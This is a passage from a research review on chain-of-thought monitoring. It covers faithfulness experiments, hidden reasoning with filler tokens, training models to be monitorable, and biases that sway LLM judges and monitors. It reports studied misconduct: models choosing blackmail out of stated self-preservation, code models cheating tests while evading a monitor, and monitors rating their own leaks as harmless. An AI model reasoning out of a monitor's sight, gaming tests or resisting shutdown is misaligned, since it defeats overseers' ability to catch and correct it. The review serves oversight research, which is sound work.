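GPT-5.2 did best on familiar material but lost much of its advantage on the new problems. It still beat the word-frequency classifier on those problems, but a probe that reads activations across the whole trace beat both. Averaged over the seven main tasks, all the trained classifiers did better out of distribution than the GPT-5.2 monitors, though seven tasks are too few for a firm ranking. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which presents five of the tasks, likewise concludes that standard language-model monitors struggle to generalise.

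These results show that a capable language model can miss information that a simpler method finds, but not that trained classifiers are generally better monitors. Ivanova and colleagues favoured tasks on which language models fell short, to encourage new methods. The classifiers learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 received a few at most. The researchers also tested only one language model, at medium reasoning effort, and several of the tasks have little to do with misconduct.

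Poor thresholds explain some of the failures. A monitor may rank traces fairly well but still score badly because the best threshold for moral dilemmas is wrong for another subject. A developer can fix this with a few labelled examples from the new subject, if such examples exist.

An early version of the professor task had a problem similar to that of the 22 expert-hint cases described earlier, where checking the answer was enough to sort every case. This version allowed wrong hints, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was right. Ivanova and colleagues therefore made every hint point to the correct answer, which removed the shortcut.

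They looked for other shortcuts too. They balanced the two groups by length, because traces that are about to end tend to be long. They included nearly equal numbers of positive and negative cases from each prompt, so that recognising the prompt would not help.

The researchers could not remove every shortcut from a related task, in which a user states an opinion and the monitor must decide whether the model deferred to it. Models defer more often when they are unsure. They stopped each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and measured how evenly it spread its probability over the options. This measure of uncertainty alone predicted deference with an AUC of 0.83, although it contains no direct information about deference.

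The professor's opinion raises the same difficulty. In a pool of exam questions, it shifted answers by an average of 41 percentage points on GPQA and 58 on a set of medical questions, but by 2 points or less on MMLU and an easier science set. If an evaluator takes the swayed traces from the first two sets and the unswayed traces from the others, a monitor can do well by recognising hard questions. Comparing swayed and unswayed runs of the same question would remove that cue, but it is often uncertain whether the opinion swayed a particular run.

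## Experiments on whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A monitor can read a trace correctly and still be wrong about the model, because the trace may have played no part in the answer. In testing, this is a question about response processes, which researchers usually study by having people think aloud. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust these reports.

### What people can report about their own thinking

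In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why anyone would make it.

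Ericsson and Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked to report. Someone doing a long sum can say each subtotal as it comes up, with little effect on how they do the sum. Reports are less accurate when an experimenter asks for reasons, asks afterwards, or asks about an influence the person never noticed, such as the position of the stockings.

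A chain of thought can contain both kinds of report. The intermediate products in a written multiplication are like the spoken subtotals, while a sentence about why B seems the better option is closer to the shoppers' explanations. A model reads its own text back before it answers, so experimenters can edit the text and see whether the answer changes, an advantage they don't have with people.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

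Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, and its reasoning traces averaged four sentences.

In the first experiment, researchers cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not determine it. In the second, they had another model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the text.

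The table gives results for four of the tasks. The two middle columns are roughly the average share of cut or corrupted traces that led to a different answer.

| Task | Trace cut short | Error inserted | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 points |
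| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a developer can't use a gain in accuracy to measure how much a model relies on its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the trace carried hidden information. A model that had not seen the question paraphrased the trace, and accuracy stayed about the same. Finally, they replaced the whole trace with rows of dots to test whether the model merely needed more computation before answering, but the dots did not help.

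On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the larger model relied less on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent knowledge of the model's internal process. Each test can rule out one way for a trace to be unfaithful, but passing all of them does not prove a trace faithful.

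### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Forcing an early answer can hide the importance of a plan. Suppose the third sentence of a trace is "I'll convert everything to decimal", and the conversion comes forty sentences later. A model forced to answer after the third sentence will probably fail, so the plan appears to have no effect and the arithmetic appears to be entirely responsible for the answer.

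Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model finish its reasoning. They generated 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it, and from the second group used only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They measured the sentence's importance as the difference between the two groups' distributions of final answers. They applied this method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations, whereas calculations had ranked first when importance was measured with forced answers.

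Removing a step from a trace is difficult because the model may write the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the content stayed out of the rest of the trace. They studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee, using 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on what the model did. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. A monitor could therefore correctly flag these traces but wrongly report self-preservation as the motive.

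Macar and colleagues also found a weakness in the older method of editing by hand. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with that meaning, some of these sentences eliminated the blackmail. Models often ignored or overrode text that they would not have written. So when an inserted error has no effect, the model may have detected the foreign sentence, and the result is poor evidence that it ignores its own reasoning.

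They also took pieces of traces that the model wrote when given a professor's hint and put them into prompts without the hint, much as Zaman and Srivastava did. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the pieces got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. Such a trace may have no single sentence that a monitor could identify as the cause of the answer.

### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

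Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step by how much it changed the chance of the trace's own final answer:

$$\text{effect of a step} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{trace up to and including it}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{trace before it})$$

They estimated each chance from 50 continuations. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up, and the chance did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, although the two sentences look equally important to a reader.

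The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of steps met this definition in the main test set, which came from a small Qwen model. Language models that read the traces were poor at finding these steps. On a standard ranking measure, the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the labels. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on traces with right answers. The higher figure may overstate their ability, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the line that states the answer.

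This is a problem for monitors meant to identify why a model did something, but less of one for monitors that only predict what the model will do.

A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If a model would do the same calculation however its trace began, writing the calculation down does not change the probability of the answer, even though the model could not reach the answer without it. The same problem affects a test of ethical judgements by Du and colleagues. A consequential step appeared in 58% of traces when the prompt gave no cue, compared with 15% when it suggested an answer. The model followed the suggestion 95% of the time, so individual steps had little room to change its answer.

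Du and colleagues also found that larger models more often had a high chance of reaching the correct answer from the first step, and concluded that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But in every continuation the model writes out the rest of its reasoning, so a high chance at the start may mean only that the model reliably reasons its way to the answer.

### Comparing the text with the model's activations

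Researchers need to look inside a model or make it answer early to find out whether it already has its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did both with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations and forced the model to answer immediately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the monitor, read the same text and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any.

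On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor took much longer to identify the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one trace, the model went through all four options three times with no change in the probe's confidence.

For DeepSeek-R1, all three methods began near chance on GPQA's graduate-level questions and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. From MMLU to GPQA, this difference fell from 0.417 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.435 to 0.227 for GPT-OSS, which still showed a gap on the hard questions.

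A probe can show that a model's activations contain an answer without showing that the model uses it. The forced answers are stronger evidence that it does, since the model produces them. The model might still keep writing to check an answer it already has. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens, so any such checking had little effect on accuracy.

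Some of the text did reflect changes in which answer the model favoured. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less certain. But they tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction for one model and come before it for the other.

Researchers can also use activations to check resampling. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much each later sentence changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but only at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Noise in both methods lowers these correlations. The correlations support the claim that resampling detects something real inside the model, but they are too weak to justify much confidence in any one sentence's score.

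### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A monitor that reads only text cannot observe reasoning that a model does in its activations without writing it down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formally define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds describe how much hidden computation a model's design permits, and a trained model may use far less.

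On hard problems, models still depend heavily on their written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) replaced finished chains of thought with filler and made the models answer immediately. Four open-weight models lost between 52 and 60 percentage points of accuracy on MATH-500 problems, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on a set of competition problems.

But models have become better at answering without written reasoning. Lanham's filler dots gave no benefit in 2023. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. Adding meaningless filler before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code. Filler such as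 a fixed list of animals raised accuracy by up to 13 points. The filler also let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without doing worse on its visible task.

The filler may not always work by giving the model room to calculate. Some kinds lowered accuracy, and in one experiment the gain remained when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the model could not have used them to work on it. Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler would help a model evade a monitor in realistic conditions.

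A more direct measure is the length of task that a model can complete without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff set out to estimate this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They warn that if models can reason at length without a chain of thought, monitors could not easily catch dangerous planning. Such models might also become harder to understand, because human text would no longer constrain their reasoning and it might drift further from human patterns of thought.

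The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers monitoring most effective against harms that require complex reasoning (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). Developers would have to keep checking which harms those are, since there may be fewer of them as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

### Training traces to be informative

Developers could also try to put more information into the text. Rewarding a model for satisfying a particular monitor risks teaching it to fool that monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that involves no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour. The model writes $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for one prompt $x$, each followed by an output $o_i$ of $|o_i|$ tokens, and the reward for trace $i$ is

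$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Suppose one of four traces ends in the single token B. The model gives B a probability of 0.8 after that trace, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$. If B were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero.

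Capping the reward for the top quarter of traces focuses the training on the least informative ones. The training also penalises changes in what the model does after a given trace. Without that penalty, a model could raise its reward by developing a code in which some innocent phrase means "cheat".

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a small coding model they had trained to pass the visible tests and to keep a monitor from detecting that its programs failed other tests.

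| Training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

In another experiment, they trained GPT-OSS 120B to produce shorter traces and then applied their method. On GPQA, this recovered 56% of the lost legibility and coverage, as rated by another language model, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. The method also helped models that had not been degraded. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors predicted unsafe responses with a balanced accuracy 3 to 11 points higher than before.

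Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways monitoring results can improve. A model may keep its behaviour and reveal it, or it may switch to different reasoning and different behaviour. In the coding experiment, most of the gain in correct programs came from the switch. That is welcome, but it makes the rise in the true-positive rate from 1.4% to 37.4% harder to interpret, because the remaining cheating may be the kind that is easiest to spot.

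Predicting the output better does not make a trace faithful either. A trace that reads "I'll answer B" predicts the output perfectly but gives no reason for it. If the professor's remark makes the model choose B every time, B is equally likely after every trace. The reward is then zero whether or not the trace mentions the professor, so the training gives the model no incentive to mention the remark. Anwar and colleagues had shown in their earlier paper that a monitor needs the trace and output to share some information, but that this alone is not enough. They describe their aim as a weaker property than faithfulness.

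Traces can become easier to monitor while the answer draws on them less. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. When monitorability was higher, the answer often attended less to the reasoning and more to the prompt. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but the result is a reason not to treat a monitorability score as a measure of what drives the answer.

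Anwar and colleagues tested influence separately, using Du and colleagues' method. The share of traces with at least one consequential step rose in all six comparisons, by between 1.5 and 8 percentage points, though the 95% intervals overlapped each time. The traces also grew longer, in one case from 35 sentences to 78, which gives a consequential step more chances to occur. Such steps made up a smaller share of the text than before, except in the models with shortened traces. Nobody has yet shown that the gains persist after further training or when the model is under pressure to evade a monitor.

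## Experiments on what else moves a monitor's verdict

Even if a trace accurately records what a model did, a monitor's verdict may depend on other features of the trace, such as how confident it sounds. To look for this construct-irrelevant variance, experimenters hold the target property fixed, change one other feature and count how many verdicts change. Suppose a monitor flags a trace in which a model edits its own tests. If the flag disappears when an experimenter adds two paragraphs of harmless repetition, the extra text probably caused the change, since the model still edited the tests. Some verdicts change by chance, so the experimenter should also rerun the monitor on unedited traces.

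Most of these experiments tested judges, which are language models that score or compare finished answers, summaries or stories. The two exceptions are *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026), which tested monitors that search a reasoning trace for errors, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026), which tested monitors of code and agents' actions. Judges and monitors are often the same models with different instructions, so a cue that sways a judge is worth testing on a monitor, but its effect there may be larger or smaller.

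### Labels around the text

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair they added invented labels, such as a date of 2025 for the first text and 1950 for the second, and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the recent date and 42% when it had the old one. Swapping "expert" and "unknown source" labels moved its choices by 18 points. The judges' explanations never mentioned a label and instead cited qualities such as clarity.

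The 30-point difference for dates is a net figure. If 35 verdicts moved towards the recent date and 5 moved away from it, the difference would be 30 points even though 40 verdicts had changed.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Dates and education had the largest effects. Swapping the dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points. Gender and ethnicity labels had small, inconsistent effects. Most explanations again left the labels out, but two judges often mentioned them on factual questions:

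| Label | Judge | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% |
| Date | Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% |
| Date | Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% |
| Ethnicity | Gemma 3 27B | 0 points | 25% |
| Ethnicity | Qwen3-235B | 3 points | 46% |

A monitor's explanation can omit a label that changed the verdict or mention one that made almost no difference. Swapping the monitored models' names and comparing the verdicts is therefore a more reliable way for a developer to learn whether the name affects a monitor than reading its explanations.

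*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied whether judges adapt their explanations to labels. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which compared pairs of summaries. The labels attributed each summary to a language model or an older summarising program. The judges saw no labels (blind), the correct labels (true), the same labels swapped (flipped) or a credible-looking but uninformative badge (placebo). In most experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so "true" and "flipped" were just opposite ways of assigning the labels.

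The researchers measured what share of the movement away from the blind verdicts went towards the summary the label favoured. With ordinary instructions, the share was 1.00 for all five judges under true labels, about 1.00 for three of them under placebo badges, and about zero under flipped labels. A judge that followed labels should have followed the flipped ones too. Perhaps any label pushed verdicts in one direction, whatever it said. A share of 1.00 can also come from a very small movement, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

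Their evidence of rationalisation is somewhat stronger. When judges gave a verdict under flipped labels and then saw the true labels, they changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. Even when a label did not change the verdict, it changed the explanation considerably. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, between a quarter and just over two-fifths of these explanations were closer in wording to the description of the favoured label than to its opposite, and placebo badges had about as much effect as real labels.

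### Length, confidence and persuasion

Like essay-scoring programs, language-model judges can reward length. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant text, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Making the tone more assertive without changing the facts had about the same effect.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive appeals to wrong solutions of mathematics problems. The appeals were irrelevant to the mathematics, but they swayed all 14 model judges and raised scores by up to 8% on average. Larger models were not much more resistant, and prompts designed to counter the effect removed only part of it.

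Plausibility is a harder cue to classify, because sound reasoning is real evidence that an answer is right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges an answer and the reasoning behind it. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence, but chains that only seemed high-quality misled them too. A monitor can't avoid this cue by ignoring the reasoning, because it has to assess that reasoning.

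### A shifted threshold or a lost ability to discriminate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether a plausible explanation makes a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more lenient. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without a supporting explanation. The judges had no reference answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

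| | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, the first row gives the judges' true-positive rate and the second their false-positive rate. Both rates fell because the judges accepted more answers, incorrect and correct. The additional correct answers they accepted offset most of the loss in accuracy, which fell by less than two points from 58.3%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change.

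Psychologists analyse yes-or-no judgements like these with signal detection theory. It assumes that every case gives the judge some amount of evidence, that the amounts for real and innocent cases follow two normal curves of equal width, and that the judge flags any case above a threshold. Two numbers then describe the judge:

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\,]$$

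TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The value $d'$, the distance between the two curves, measures the judge's ability to discriminate. With the formula written this way, $c$ falls as the judge becomes less willing to flag.

Using the averages in the table, a plain justification changes the two numbers as follows:

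$$d': 0.54 \rightarrow 0.61, \qquad c: -0.46 \rightarrow -0.84$$

Cai and colleagues calculated $d'$ and $c$ separately for each judge and then averaged them. With a plain justification, $c$ fell by 0.39, while the average change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from zero. The justification thus made the judges more lenient without clearly affecting how well they discriminated on average. However, $d'$ rose for about half of the judges and fell for the others.

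Explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. The leniency therefore seems to come from support for the specific answer, not from the extra text itself. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same average effect as plain justifications.

Moving a monitor's threshold back can correct a shift but cannot restore a lost ability to discriminate. The correction works only if the shift is similar for every trace. If some traces are much more plausible than others, a threshold strict enough for the plausible ones will cause false alarms on the rest.

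### Instructions that include the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested how telling a monitor the right answer affects its verdict. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists checked 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author combined the results. 130 solutions were free of errors, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Those 24 most resemble cheating on a coding test, where the result looks fine but the model's method does not.

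Giving eight monitors the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy at detecting errors from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, where they flagged 30 percentage points more. They flagged about 8 points fewer of the 24 traces with a right answer and faulty reasoning (confidence interval from 20 fewer to 3 more). The monitors seem to have compared final answers more than they checked the reasoning. GPT-5.4 had similar help when it sorted all 22 expert-hint cases correctly.

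Seven of the monitors then read the same traces with a false answer that the instructions called correct:

| Traces | Answer given as correct | Change in share flagged, compared with the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 82 with a wrong conclusion | The trace's own wrong conclusion | Down 66 points |
| 50 without errors | A wrong answer from another model | Up 58 points |

All seven monitors moved in the same direction on both sets. The 58-point rise was partly expected, since it is reasonable to trust an answer that the instructions call correct. But in 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error at an interior step of a derivation that had no errors.

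The 66-point fall is harder to justify. It left the monitors' flagging rate 39 points lower than when they had no answer, even though they had been warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. The agreement between answer and trace apparently kept the monitors from reporting errors they would otherwise have found.

The evidence from the 24 traces is weaker than the evidence from the swaps because the sample is small and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of the traces. The swaps compare each monitor with itself on the same trace, so an occasional wrong label matters less.

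### Monitors that review their own work

A monitor may also judge an action differently if the action appears to be its own. Khullar and colleagues had ten models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. They showed the same action either as something a user had supplied in a new conversation or as the monitor's own earlier turn in an existing one.

In the test on code, ratings in a new conversation separated working patches from failing ones with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the monitor's earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Since AUC does not depend on a threshold, the drop means the monitor became worse at telling working patches from failing ones, whereas Cai and colleagues found leniency.

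In some extreme cases from a simulation involving confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting reasoning models think longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

The action's position in the conversation caused the bias, while stating that the monitor had written the action did not. The effect was strongest when the monitor really had produced the action. An evaluation that uses stored examples from other models can therefore overstate how well a self-monitor will perform in use. The high AUC in new conversations suggests that a developer can avoid much of the problem by starting a fresh conversation for each review, but this would not remove the errors that related models share.

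### The two-sided test

A monitor that always gave the same verdict would pass every test of irrelevant cues. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore add a second requirement. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the property unchanged, and must change it when a small edit changes the property. They define

$$S = P(\text{verdict stays} \mid \text{property unchanged}), \qquad R = P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{property changed})$$

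$S$ is invariance and $R$ is responsiveness. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. The average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 for both judges, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately. Neither number limits the other, so a developer could stop every known irrelevant cue from changing a monitor's verdict and still learn nothing about $R$.

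One experiment tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from "may help adults with mild asthma" to "may help people with asthma". Others strengthened the claim, for example to "helps adults with mild asthma". Neutral edits changed formatting, register or word order.

Language models wrote and screened the edits, but three people independently judged whether each one changed what the claim asserts. An edit counted only if at least two of the three confirmed its intended effect and the three agreed often enough on edits of that type. This left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the property and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

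None of the edits that added length were kept. The model that wrote them kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after the researchers filtered these out, the annotators disagreed about whether extra detail changes a claim. The invariance score therefore doesn't cover length, the irrelevant cue that people most often suspect of affecting a monitor's verdict.

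A judge can raise $R$ by changing its threshold, but this lowers $S$. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a numerical grade and set the thresholds themselves, so that every judge had an $S$ of at least 0.90. The table gives results for four of the seven judges and the overall average.

| Judge | Invariance $S$ | Responsiveness $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
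| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average of all seven | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people could see. They detected wider scope more often (0.383) than greater strength (0.262), and removing a hedge changed the verdict 21% of the time. These were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current monitors may do better. The abstract states that scope and strength respond in opposite ways to a demand for accuracy, but the results section lists that experiment as not measured.

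Chen and colleagues think low responsiveness went unnoticed partly because the usual test sets are too easy to match. Simple predictors that use only surface features, such as length and formatting, reproduced 55% to 67% of the preferences in four public sets, where guessing would give 50%. On one of them, RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response matched the preferred response 59.7% of the time. A judge's agreement with such labels is informative only insofar as it exceeds that of these predictors.

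### A paired test for a monitor

Suppose a developer has a monitor meant to detect tampering with tests. The developer writes three versions of a trace and changes the record of the model's actions to match each.

| Version | Trace | Tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The last test fails. I could edit its expected value, but that would hide the bug, so I'll fix the rounding. | No |
| Reworded | One test still fails. Editing its expected value would only hide the bug. I'll fix the rounding instead. | No |
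| Changed | The last test fails. I could fix the rounding, but that would take too long, so I'll edit its expected value. | Yes |

The developer makes 100 such sets and has people confirm the labels. If the monitor gives the original and reworded versions the same verdict in 94 sets, $S$ is 0.94. If it gives the original and changed versions different verdicts in 40 sets, $R$ is 0.40. A monitor that flags any trace containing "expected value" would flag all three versions, so it would have an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0.

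The definitions count changes in verdict without checking whether either verdict is right. A monitor that flagged every innocent trace and passed every guilty one would score 1 on both. The developer should also count how many verdicts change in the right direction, which in this case is from unflagged to flagged.

The test suits properties that the trace and the actions together determine, but not hint use, because editing the text afterwards cannot change whether the hint influenced the original run.

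### What debiasing costs

Telling the monitor what to disregard or how to proceed is the obvious remedy, but it can have side effects. Tapwal and colleagues told their judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing a summary. This increased the effect of padding from 4–11 points to 9–14 points, perhaps because longer text seemed more complete.

In a method that worked much better, the judges first wrote notes with supporting quotations and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Padding then moved verdicts by at most 2 points. The judges also declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs under blind conditions, compared with almost none under the ordinary instructions. Ties were appropriate because most pairs were paraphrases. The result doesn't show whether the judges would still choose when one summary was better.

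*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined that question for citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citation-like formatting in 86% of comparisons. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this kind of preference. The study then used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations omitted or weakened a necessary reasoning step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

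Under an instruction to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and both called the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, the rates fell to 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5's fell to 2%. That instruction required ties in some circumstances, so the milder one is better evidence of what a developer would encounter. The judges still recognised obviously wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test with only such cases would not have shown that they chose the complete answer less often.

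Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost resolution by splitting the task into two calls. In the first, the judge rewrote each answer as a plain record that kept the reasoning and noted missing support but dropped the citations. In the second, it compared the records. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time. Part of the judging may already happen in the first call, since the record notes what is missing.

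Cai and colleagues found that the effect of prompt changes also varies across models. With persuasive explanations present, an instruction to judge conservatively made Gemma 3 12B reject 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but made InternVL3.5 8B reject one point fewer. A developer would have to measure the effect on each monitor and also check innocent traces, since a stricter monitor may raise more false alarms.

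A monitor could use a similar two-step method, in which one call lists in neutral language what the model did and considered, and a second call judges the list. The first call might omit the remark that reveals an intention, so the developer would need to test responsiveness again. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the second call and the longer prompts made a comparison cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. A developer who monitors millions of traces might use the method only for those that score close to the threshold.

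## Comparisons of several monitors on the same reasoning

If two monitors report different rates of misconduct on the same traces, the difference must come from the monitors. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 traces from *Lie to Me*, in which 12 open-weight models had switched to a hinted answer. Each classifier checked every trace for an acknowledgement of the hint.

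| Classifier | How it works | Traces with an acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Runs the keyword search, then has three language models vote on traces without a match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The gap was wider for some models. The pipeline found acknowledgements in 94.8% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and Sonnet found them in 74.8%. Chen and colleagues had reported 39% with a different prompt and model version. The choice of classifier also changed the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline but seventh under Sonnet, and OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings correlated at 0.67, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

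### Mention and dependence

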